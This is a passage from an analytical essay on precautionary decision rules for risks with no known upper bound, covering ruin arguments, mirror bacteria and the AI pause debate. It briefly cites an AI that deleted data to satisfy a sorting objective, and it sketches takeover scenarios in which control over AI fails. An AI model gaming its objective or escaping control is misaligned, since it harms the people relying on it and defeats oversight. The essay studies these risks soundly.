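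Steel's rule lets the strength of the evidence, the severity of the harm and the choice of precaution vary, but requires them to be in proportion. This means a precaution must be both consistent and efficient. It is consistent if the rule used to justify it does not also recommend against it, and efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent options. Users of the rule first decide how safe they want to be, then accept the weakest evidence of danger that still gives consistent advice. A missing bound may therefore be enough to justify a precaution in some cases but not in others.

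### The ruin argument

The strictest of these rules comes from *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014). The probability theorist Nassim Nicholas Taleb and his four co-authors want society to refuse any action suspected of risking severe harm to everyone until there is "scientific near-certainty" that it is safe. They apply this rule only to ruin, by which they mean harm that spreads through a whole system and that nobody can undo, such as human extinction. If an activity is suspected of risking ruin, a missing bound is enough to forbid it, however much people would lose by giving it up.

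Part of their case concerns repetition. If each of *n* independent actions has a probability *p* of causing ruin, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If an action carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of ruin, the chance of ruin after taking it 1,000 times is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. After 5,000 times, the chance is over 99%. Taleb and colleagues conclude that society must treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

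For someone who takes the risk once, the probability is still 1 in 1,000. The calculation applies to a single decision if that decision starts a continuing exposure, such as running a machine that carries the same risk every year. It also applies if the reason for accepting this risk would equally justify accepting the next 999. But ruin is not inevitable if the risks shrink quickly enough. If the first action has a 1 in 1,000 risk and each later action has half the risk of the previous one, the total risk never exceeds 1 in 500.

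The risks must also be independent, and often they are not. Suppose biologists think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a new microbe can survive in the wild, and that it would cause a disaster if it did. If it can't survive, releasing it 1,000 times is as harmless as releasing it once, so the total risk remains 1 in 1,000. The doubt about strangelets was largely of this kind, because physicists did not know whether dangerous ones could exist. The ruin argument is therefore stronger against a long series of different hazardous technologies than against repeated use of one.

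Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely bad because it lasts forever. An infinite *L* makes the threshold *c*/*L* zero, so no bound above zero would be low enough. Two options that each carry some chance of ruin also can't be compared, since both have an infinite expected loss. They answer that some risks are practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years. But this relies on our own survival as evidence, which Tegmark and Bostrom had shown to be a weak basis for a bound, and a new technology has no such record.

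They use the rule to argue for severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread and breed with wild plants. They do not use it to argue for a ban on small amounts of nuclear power, because they expect its accidents to stay local. They compare growing modified crops to prevent famine with playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. Their standard of evidence would be very hard to meet, because they hold that experiments cannot reveal every effect on a complex system and that an absence of harm is weak evidence without a very long history. A crop that nobody may plant widely can never acquire such a history, so in practice the limits could be permanent.

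| Rule | Is a missing bound enough to restrict? |
|---|---|
| Rio, Principle 15 | No, but uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Yes, once there is a threat, though the precaution may fall short of a ban |
| Gardiner | Only if the danger is realistic and stopping costs little that people value |
| Sunstein | Enough for special precautions, but a ban depends on the harm it would do |
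| Steel | Only if the same rule does not also forbid the restriction |
| Taleb and colleagues | Yes, if the suspected harm is global and irreversible |

### Does the rule forbid everything?

Stopping an activity can also have consequences that nobody can bound. Someone who bans a new vaccine technology cannot rule out that the next pandemic will kill billions of people without it. A rule that forbade any action whose possible harm had no known bound would therefore forbid both the vaccine technology and the ban.

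The philosopher Neil Manson made this objection to what he called the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility of catastrophe requires precautions. Turner and Hartzell compare his objection to a familiar reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God to avoid the possibility of eternal punishment. For all anyone knows, there may be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest, so if bare possibilities count, they count against believing as well as for it.

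Sunstein applies the same reasoning to regulation. Every policy poses some possible risk to health, safety or the environment, so a rule that requires regulation whenever such a risk exists would forbid both regulating and not regulating. The philosopher Martin Peterson considered a rule that rules out every option with a non-zero chance of an outcome worse than some limit, which leaves nothing to choose if every option has such a chance. Peterson later argued that any serious version of the precautionary principle conflicts with reasonable conditions of rational choice. The economist Alan Randall replied that Peterson's proof assumes people can list all the outcomes, rank them and compare their likelihoods, while precautionary rules are meant for cases where they can't.

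Most defenders answer the broader objection by requiring a plausible danger before the burden of proof shifts. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, quotes a version that applies only if there is "a scientifically plausible mechanism" by which an activity can lead to a catastrophe. The German court that considered the LHC required something similar. The philosopher David Resnik distinguishes plausibility from probability. Scientists can regard a threat as plausible because it fits established theory or resembles a past event, and still consider it extremely unlikely. Requiring plausibility therefore excludes Manson's imaginary gods without an estimate of probability.

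But a plausibility test needs a standard for how much evidence of danger is enough. If the slightest hint is enough, the rule will apply to nearly every activity. Turner and Hartzell warn that if the test requires strong evidence, the rule will not apply where scientists are uncertain, which is where people wanted it. Some precautions also have plausible dangers themselves. Banning a vaccine, for example, could realistically lead to a pandemic that the vaccine could have stopped. Both the vaccine and the ban may then pose realistic dangers, so Steel argues that an evidence threshold does not cure the incoherence by itself.

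His own consistency requirement deals with such cases by changing the rule or the precaution. If banning the vaccine technology could itself cause a catastrophe, a government cannot justify the ban by a rule against everything that could cause one. It might demand stronger evidence of danger before acting, or choose a less dangerous precaution, such as restricting the work to secure laboratories. The requirement prevents contradictory advice, but it can leave a government unable to justify a ban even when the bound is missing. Supporters of restriction must therefore examine the consequences of stopping as carefully as those of going ahead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that in many past cases the harms of acting and of waiting were far from equal, so the comparison can favor one side.

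Another reply is that a delay usually loses much less than a catastrophe would. Suppose a technology would bring steady benefits for 500 years. A five-year delay forfeits 1% of them, while a catastrophe forfeits them all. Counting only these benefits, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. A smaller reduction could be enough, since a catastrophe would also destroy much else. Because people can lift a ban later but cannot reverse an extinction, a temporary stop is one way to keep open the option Sunstein describes.

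This reply depends on the delay ending. If no possible evidence could satisfy the people who imposed the delay, the loss is permanent. Even a short delay can do irreversible harm, for example to patients who die waiting for a treatment, and opponents of an AI pause make the same point about AI. Sunstein accepts that sometimes every option involves irreversible harm.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

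Biologists faced this choice in the early 1970s, when they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. They usually put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some feared that bacteria carrying toxin genes or DNA from tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory and infect people.

In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily postpone experiments that gave bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments with DNA from animal viruses. The committee had few data and said it was worried about potential rather than demonstrated dangers. It proposed waiting until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them.

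The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the pause with safety rules. Experiments suspected of being more dangerous required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The scientists kept a ban on a few of the most dangerous experiments. They still had little new evidence that the work was safe, but they had found a less restrictive precaution, as Steel would later recommend in his efficiency requirement.

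In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued binding guidelines for the recombinant DNA research it funded. The evidence about the risks came afterwards. In 1977 specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to be turned by accident into a germ that could cause an epidemic. Government scientists also put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978 and exempted most experiments within a few years.

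The Institutes relaxed the rules because the most worrying routes to disaster looked much less plausible after scientists had examined and tested them. Nobody had calculated an upper bound on the probability of an epidemic. A rule requiring such a bound, or the very long record that Taleb and colleagues want, would have kept the restrictions in place for much longer.

According to the essay *Mirror Life*, the biotechnologist Alexander Titus argues that worst-case thinking about recombinant DNA, genetically modified organisms and synthetic cells led to repeated calls for bans, but the technologies brought benefits without the feared disasters. This is some evidence against taking every alarm at face value, but three false alarms are a small sample. By the method used for the car in the opening section, they are compatible with as many as 63% of such alarms being justified. Precautions may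 also have helped to prevent some harm. A seven-month pause sacrificed little, so it was reasonable even if the danger had always been unlikely.

### Mirror bacteria, 2024–2026

Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things use almost exclusively left-handed amino acids to build proteins and right-handed sugars to build DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. No such organism exists, and chemists can so far make only some of its parts.

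In December 2024 the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues, including two Nobel laureates, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create a mirror organism without compelling evidence of safety. Several of them had hoped to make one, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* recounts, but they changed their minds after studying what might happen if one escaped.

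Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium, whose molecules are reversed. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. It could not use many of the nutrients that ordinary bacteria live on, but some, such as glycerol, are identical to their mirror images, as *Biological risk from the mirror world* explains. A sufficiently robust mirror bacterium might therefore survive and spread.

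The researchers wrote that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. They did not claim that this was likely. This is the missing-bound argument, with a 299-page technical report to establish that the danger is plausible. The argument can persuade people who think a disaster is unlikely. Chemists who proposed a method for detecting mirror life call it a "low-likelihood but high-severity" threat, according to Nield in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*.

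Stopping would also give up unusually little. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that mirror bacteria, by most accounts, lack substantial potential benefits. Individual mirror molecules are more useful because the body breaks them down slowly, so they could make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. A ban on the cells alone therefore meets Gardiner's conditions. It also passes Steel's tests, since nobody has described a plausible way for the absence of mirror bacteria to cause a catastrophe and the ban still allows the useful chemistry. Wingspread and the ruin argument support it too. The rules agree because the case is easy in the way Steel described, so it does little to show which of them is right when stopping would give up a lot.

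Some scientists doubt parts of the biological argument. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported one critic's complaint that the 2024 work said too little about how immune systems might respond and about the many drugs that might help. British government advisers noted that a bacterium's reversed structure could help it evade immunity but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells. These doubts lower the estimate of the danger but don't set an upper bound on it. Researchers could learn more by testing mirror molecules on immune cells, but they cannot observe how a whole mirror organism would behave in the wild without making one.

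Since 2024 several bodies have adopted the same standard. Participants at a 2025 conference marking fifty years since Asilomar signed an appeal against creating mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

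Scientists have meanwhile come closer to making mirror life. In February 2026, WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* noted that they had begun early work towards mirror bacteria. In March, according to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing, citing enzymes that laboratories had already built. KZ24's Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy in July to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life, and that specialists met in Singapore in September to discuss the problem.

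The remaining dispute is mostly about how early to stop. Mirror genomes and mirror versions of the cell's protein-making machinery could be steps towards a living mirror cell, but research on them may also lead to drugs. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, says that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (MIT Technology Review, 2026) reports that he and others consider a broad moratorium on early-stage research premature. Such a moratorium would sacrifice much more than a ban on the finished organism, and Gardiner's second condition might no longer hold. But if only the last step were banned, safety would depend on the restraint of every laboratory that had completed the earlier ones.

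## Does uncertainty about AI count for or against restriction? 2023–2026

Few people would lose anything if mirror bacteria were never created, but a halt to advanced AI could sacrifice much more, and some countries might ignore it. People therefore disagree more sharply about how to act on AI while its risk is unknown. The disagreement became very public in March 2023, when many AI scientists signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

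### Cowen, Alexander and the alien starship

That month the economist Tyler Cowen argued against stopping, in an essay later republished as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). He wrote that nobody at the start of printing or the fossil fuel era knew what changes it would bring, and that nobody can know this about AI. He therefore refused to debate forecasts of extinction on their own terms. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He also distrusted long arguments about the distant future. He thought people who keep arguing become gloomier, because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society might hold together.

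Cowen anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replied that staying on the ground was not an option, because Americans' decades of relative safety and slow technological change were ending whatever they did about AI. He thought going ahead would at least bring benefits, including help against other threats to humanity and a longer American lead over China. If Americans waited, they might face a Chinese version of the same problem, and he saw no prospect of an international agreement.

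Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* on Astral Codex Ten (MR is Marginal Revolution, Cowen's blog). The fallacy is to reason that because nobody can predict how a situation will turn out, it will turn out fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, Alexander argued, nobody would know what to expect, but few people would conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

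Alexander looked for a stronger version of Cowen's argument and rejected three. The first was that extinction is unlikely because no major invention has ever wiped out humanity. But about a dozen times a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier human-like one, and by his count the earlier one died out every time. Someone would have to argue for why one comparison is better than the other. The second was that extinction has a 1% chance because it is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. But the outcomes need not be equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by inventing more of them. The third was that people should treat a risk as zero until someone proves it exists. Alexander recalled doctors who told the public to relax about the new coronavirus because no study had shown that it spread between people. He put the chance that AI causes extinction at 33%.

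Cowen called Alexander's reply a "gross misrepresentation" in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He said Alexander had ignored his main point, that AI development was happening anyway, as well as the argument about China and the possibility that nobody can make AI much safer before seeing more of it. In May, he said in EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that people worried about AI were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state because of a risk that was far from certain.

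Alexander's starship example shows that not knowing whether a catastrophe will happen does not make it unlikely. The example does little to rebut the claim that nobody can stop AI, because that claim does not depend on ignorance. A pause that removes only a small fraction of the risk may not be worth imposing even when the danger is large. But the case for going ahead then relies on forecasts about Washington and Beijing, which may also be wrong. Being ignorant of a technology's distant effects also does not mean being ignorant of everything about it. A reader of Mowshowitz's *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* pointed out that engineers can predict that a particular reactor design might melt down.

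Alexander's own rule for total ignorance doesn't work either. He wrote that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. By that rule, "the aliens will kill us all", "the aliens will trade with us" and "the aliens will fly past" would each get 50%, although at most one can be true. So ignorance alone justifies neither a high probability nor a low one.

Some pessimists reply that ignorance is a reason for more worry when failure is the normal result. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, an essay by an AI safety researcher, contrasts airliners, which crash only if several things go wrong together, with new software, which usually fails the first time someone runs it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental tasks.) If a company's security engineers don't understand its systems, the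 company should expect more break-ins. The researcher sketches how someone might start with a 99% chance that AGI goes badly, allow for pleasant surprises, and still end at 90%. Commenters objected that the comparison with untested software is the very point sceptics dispute. The missing-bound argument avoids that dispute, because it implies that developers should wait whether failure is normal or rare.

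### Price's low bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) proposed a rule that also works without an agreed probability: the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He wanted a slogan for this as familiar as "correlation is not causation". He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present harms. Price thought the journal could not have had the expertise to dismiss the danger with the certainty his rule requires.

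His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. Their managers at first recommended a delay, but overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected. All seven astronauts died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while NASA engineers later told the physicist Richard Feynman that it was about 1 in 100. The engineers were much closer, since NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

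Price used commercial aviation to suggest a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from an AI that could wipe out humanity. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day, or 36.5 million a year. If about three a year have serious accidents, the rate is roughly 1 in 10 million. With 8 billion people alive, that risk amounts to 800 expected deaths, about 80 times the ten deaths Kent thought people might accept for a collider. The bound is still far below the estimates in the debate about p(doom). Even the sceptical forecasters' estimate of 0.12% by 2100 was 12,000 times higher.

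But the comparison leaves out benefits. A limit that suits one flight may be too strict for a technology that might cure most diseases, because the threshold *c*/*L* depends on what people give up by stopping.

Price considered the objection that if tiny probabilities count, anyone could block anything by describing a bad enough disaster. This objection is known as Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by threatening an absurdly large harm. Price answered that decision-makers must consider the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that leading AI scientists were giving probabilities "very far from tiny". The first answer resembles the plausibility tests in many precautionary rules. The second partly relies on the high-probability argument, and it fails if the experts' estimates are worthless.

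Price's bar is mainly for deciding whether to take a risk seriously. He borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who notes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms so as not to miss a heart attack. But a false alarm there usually means a few hours of tests for the patient, and surgeons want much better evidence before they open someone's chest. Similarly, a small chance of catastrophe can justify research, inspections and emergency plans without justifying a ban. A ban's supporters also have to show that it would remove enough of the risk, that less drastic measures would not, and that the lost benefits and new dangers are worth accepting.

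### Whether unreliable numbers can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor criticised the experts' probability estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They argued that putting a percentage on a subjective judgement makes it look more scientific than it is. They accepted that waiting for concrete evidence might mean waiting too long, but argued that governments have to set priorities and, for example, do not spend much time worrying about alien invasions.

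They also argued that a forecaster's record is of little use in judging their forecasts of rare or unique events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a hundred possible disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a one-in-a-million chance. If none of them happens, the second looks slightly better. But if the first was right, and the disasters were independent, there was a 37% chance that none would happen (0.99^100). Knowing how well each forecaster predicts elections does not help to decide between them either.

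The two still recommended that governments adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. In 2025 they developed this into the view that AI is a "normal technology", which will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. They want governments to collect better evidence about AI's harms and make society more resilient to them, and they oppose confining powerful AI to a few approved developers.

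Tokson replied in *Lawfare* that regulators have long acted without exact numbers, for instance on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. He thought his opponents' starting principle, that the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs, would invalidate a great many existing laws. He conceded that AI's risks are more uncertain than those in the other fields, and that regulation might be unjustified if its likely costs exceeded its benefits, but he argued that uncertainty alone does not rule out regulation.

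Tokson also argued that estimates of extinction risk have a basis. Forecasters can divide the path to disaster into steps, find a precedent for each and multiply the probabilities. The precedents include programs that beat people at chess and Go, and an AI system that was trained to sort data quickly and learned to delete the data because that was quickest. Invasive species have also driven native animals extinct, and people have raised the rate of extinctions to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level.

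Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps makes a forecast easier to criticise, but not necessarily more accurate. A reader of AI as Normal Technology tried it with five steps: people build AGI (95%), they build powerful agents before controlling them becomes easy (65%), control fails (20%), the AI is able to take over (50%), and no friendly AI stops it (15%). These figures multiply to about 1%. Someone slightly more worried might choose 95%, 80%, 50%, 70% and 50%, and get 13%. The precedents are too loosely comparable to rule out either set of figures. Another reader objected that many companies will build many systems, so a disaster can happen in more ways than one chain of steps suggests.

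The unreliability of these numbers is a serious problem for the high-probability argument, but it does not weaken the factual premise of the missing-bound argument, that nobody has shown the risk to be acceptably low. If every estimate is untrustworthy, the low ones are too, so none can serve as a safety bound. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists, argues this way in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He treats expert surveys as an important signal but not a sufficient basis for policy. He puts more weight on the fact that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence behave as intended, and wants "very strong evidence" before anyone concludes there is nothing to worry about.

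Narayanan and Kapoor's political principle is a better answer than their criticism of forecasts to the argument that AI should be restricted because no one can put an upper limit on the risk. If the state must justify every restriction to reasonable people who doubt the danger, developers remain free when no one knows how large the danger is. But states often place the burden of proof on the developer instead. A drug company must test a new medicine before selling it, even if regulators have no particular reason to think it harmful. Most people accept this rule without agreeing on how dangerous the medicine is. The rule is easier to accept for medicines than for AI, however, because drug companies know which trials they have to run.

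Their test for policies is also stricter than it sounds. It requires a measure to do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, which rules out any precaution that does some harm and whose only benefit is to reduce that risk. The same test would rule out fire insurance, which is a waste of money if the house never burns down. One of their readers asked why policies should not also have to be helpful if the risk is high. The same reader noticed that they had called restrictions likely to increase the risk of extinction. That is hard to know if nobody can estimate the risk, because the uncertainty applies to the effects of a ban as well as to those of AI.

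### Chappell's 1% and Häggström's bridge

Chappell's argument requires even less information, only a 1% chance that superintelligence arrives within five years. If the chance of catastrophe after arrival were 1 in 100, the overall risk would be 1 in 10,000. But if nobody can put an upper limit on the chance of catastrophe after arrival, we can't say that the overall risk is that low.

One critic objected that superintelligence is very unlikely to appear in any particular decade, and that AI safety already receives plenty of attention. Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely to appear in a decade of rapid and surprising progress than in an average one. This reply supports the 1% figure, which many people in the field would now consider very cautious. If AI safety does already receive plenty of attention, extra research might do less good, but the danger would be no smaller.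 Neither side compares the danger with what would be lost by stopping AI development, and the case for a ban needs that comparison.

The mathematician Olle Häggström calls for AI companies to stop. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines riding in a taxi with two close relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, and Häggström thinks the head of an AI company who is about to release a more advanced model has an even stronger duty to hold back.

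Häggström admits that the taxi and AI cases differ. The taxi's risk is known, while nobody has a reliable figure for a new model. An AI might do far more good than saving five minutes, but it also endangers 8 billion people rather than four. The taxi driver at least asks his passengers. Häggström does not think everyone on Earth should have a veto, since that would stop almost every large project, but he wants something like democratic consent from a well-informed public.

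Häggström also discusses the "Faust parameter", computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI. Aaronson's is 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström does not state his own, but says that current risks are far above it, in double-digit percentages. He warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases (1 − 0.98^35 is about 51%). As with Taleb's ruin argument, the total risk grows more slowly if the releases share the same unknown danger.

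Häggström uses both arguments for restriction. He thinks the risk is high, and he says that even if others dispute this, developers must show before release that it is small. OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on his essay, and no catastrophe followed. That is weak evidence against him, because one safe jump would not show that the driver's 1% was wrong, and he was mainly worried about later, more capable models.

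The taxi example is persuasive largely because the passengers gain so little. If one of them were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, a 1% risk might be worth taking.

### Bostrom's case against a long delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make extinction risk an academic subject, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and a well-behaved superintelligence might cure disease and reverse ageing.

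In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone at once with probability *p*, a launch raises average life expectancy when

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *p* is below about 97%. In the terms used earlier, stopping forever costs 1,360 years of life per person and a catastrophe costs 1,400, so the threshold *c*/*L* is 1,360/1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life, the threshold would be 33%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 445* (2026) that Bostrom considers superintelligence worth pursuing despite a "non-zero chance" of extinction, which greatly understates how much risk the model tolerates.

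A permanent ban is easy to argue against, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk over time. The table gives the delay that maximises the life expectancy of people now alive.

| Risk if launched now | No safety progress | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
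| 20% | Launch now | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | Launch now | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Each annual fall is a proportion of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall takes a 20% risk to 18%, a gain of 2 percentage points. But in the model everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying during the year, and in 80% of cases an immediate launch would have saved them. Waiting therefore also loses about 2 points, and a long delay is not worthwhile. At an initial risk of 50%, the first year of waiting gains 5 points and loses little more than 1. The best choice in the model is then to wait until the risk has fallen to about 19% before launching.

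Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a finished system to study. Under this assumption, the best plan in his model is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. He also considers a decision-maker who has no idea how dangerous the finished system is and treats seven risk levels from 1% to 99% as equally likely, for an average of 50%. Occasional safety tests can distinguish a terrible system from a passable one, but not a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Across eight scenarios, the best policy is to wait an average of three months to five years and launch at an average risk of 4% to 21%. So if the gains are large enough, even near-total ignorance does not justify waiting for a safety bound. The earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* was less extreme but also found that risks of a few per cent could be a rational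 gamble for humanity.

### What the model leaves out

The basic model overstates the harm of a short delay. It treats 40 years of remaining life as a constant 1 in 40 chance of death each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year. The real number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or 0.8% of the population, because most people with decades left are unlikely to die soon. At that rate, waiting a year when the risk is 20% loses about 0.6 points instead of 2, and the best delay is several years rather than eight months.

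The results also depend on how much people value a very long life. Bostrom shows that delays lengthen if people care less about the distant future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the simple threshold falls from 97% to about 44%. He also allows for each extra year being worth less than the one before, using a typical figure from health economics. That figure implies that people would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, but few would. Häggström makes a similar complaint in *Full speed ahead!* He thinks most ordinary people would not accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

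Even people who want the longest possible life would disagree about timing, because the old and the sick gain most from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for better odds. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off generally favours launching sooner.

Häggström's main objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom acknowledges this, and in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he wrote that he would not argue that this is the correct stance. Counting only present lives greatly raises the reduction in risk needed to justify a delay. Suppose developers needed ten years to produce a safety bound. At present death rates, about 620 million people would die in that time, or 8% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have saved them all, and only present lives count, the wait is worthwhile only if it lowers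 the chance of extinction by more than 8 percentage points. That is impossible for someone who puts the risk at 5%, but possible for someone who puts it above 8%. If the 10¹⁷ future lives in Kent's calculation also count, a reduction of one in 100 million would be enough. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they lower the risk of extinction.

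Bengio would rather find the cure for cancer a bit later than risk everyone's life, a defense of delay that doesn't appeal to distant generations. The argument is reasonable if the delay is short and the time goes into research that makes AI safer.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also lists many ways a delay could make AI more dangerous. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances in a dangerous leap when the pause ends. Enforcement might require a surveillance state, or a temporary pause might become permanent. Bostrom considers these dangers plausible but gives no probabilities for them. Counting future generations does not favour a pause that raises the risk of extinction, because they would lose as much from a badly designed pause as from a reckless launch.

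## Asking developers to show that AI is safe, 2023–2026

The kind of delay Bostrom models ends on a planned date. Other people want a delay that would last until developers show that their systems are safe enough. Since 2023 people have proposed something like this in many letters, papers and bills, but the proposals differ on how much developers must show and what happens if they can't.

### From a six-month pause to a conditional ban

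The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) says that companies should develop powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, and that companies must justify this confidence. By this argument, a lack of justified confidence is enough to restrict development, even if catastrophe is unlikely. But the pause the letter proposed did not follow from this argument, because it would have lasted at least six months and training could then have resumed without anyone having to show that it was safe.

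"Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for AI companies and outside experts to use the pause to agree on protocols that would make AI "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the demanding standard that prosecutors must meet in a criminal trial. A footnote cites the OECD's AI principles in support, but those rule out only "unreasonable safety risk", and a developer could satisfy them while leaving considerable reasonable doubt about safety.

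In *Taking control* (2023), Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI asked governments to put the burden of proof on developers. The paper, written for the AI safety summit that Britain held that November, opens with the claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but the proposed rule would apply even if extinction were unlikely. Companies using more than a certain amount of computing power would have to present evidence that they were keeping the risk of extinction below an acceptable level. Above a higher limit, roughly the computing power used to train ChatGPT, only a single international institute could build AI systems.

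Miotti was objecting to "responsible scaling policies", in which companies promise to test their models for dangerous abilities. Miotti argued that under these policies development continues until auditors find clear evidence of danger, whereas companies in other high-risk industries are expected to provide evidence of safety. The tests also depend on a complete list of dangerous abilities and of the situations in which they matter, which nobody has.

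*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) added numerical risk limits, which developers would have to show they met. A regulator would set one for each catastrophe it wanted to prevent. The paper's limits are only illustrations, and the one for AI escaping human control is 1 in 100,000. If an escape killed everyone, a risk of that size would mean 80,000 expected deaths, 8,000 times the number Kent thought people might accept for a collider. If five companies each ran this risk every year, their combined risk would reach about 1 in 2,000 within a decade.

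In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which asks for a prohibition instead of a pause. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the early signatories included five Nobel laureates and prominent figures from the political left and right. They want the ban to remain until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

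The statement gives no probability of catastrophe and makes restriction the default until the evidence changes. It is therefore a missing-bound argument, but it asks for a scientific consensus on safety instead of a bound on the risk. Scientists can reach a consensus without a sound bound. In 1999 nearly all physicists agreed that the RHIC collider was safe, although the astronomical bounds on the risk from strangelets depended on which assumptions they chose. A sound bound might also fail to persuade everyone, and the statement does not specify how many dissenters would be too many for a consensus. The statement also requires public support, which voters could withhold even if scientists had shown the technology to be safe.

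Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, said in a debate published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* that the vagueness was deliberate because people had signed for different reasons. A former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was worried about losing control of AI, some politicians about workers becoming dependent on handouts, and religious leaders about human dignity. Tegmark hoped that broad agreement would create the political will for experts to work out the details.

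### Slowing down in 2026

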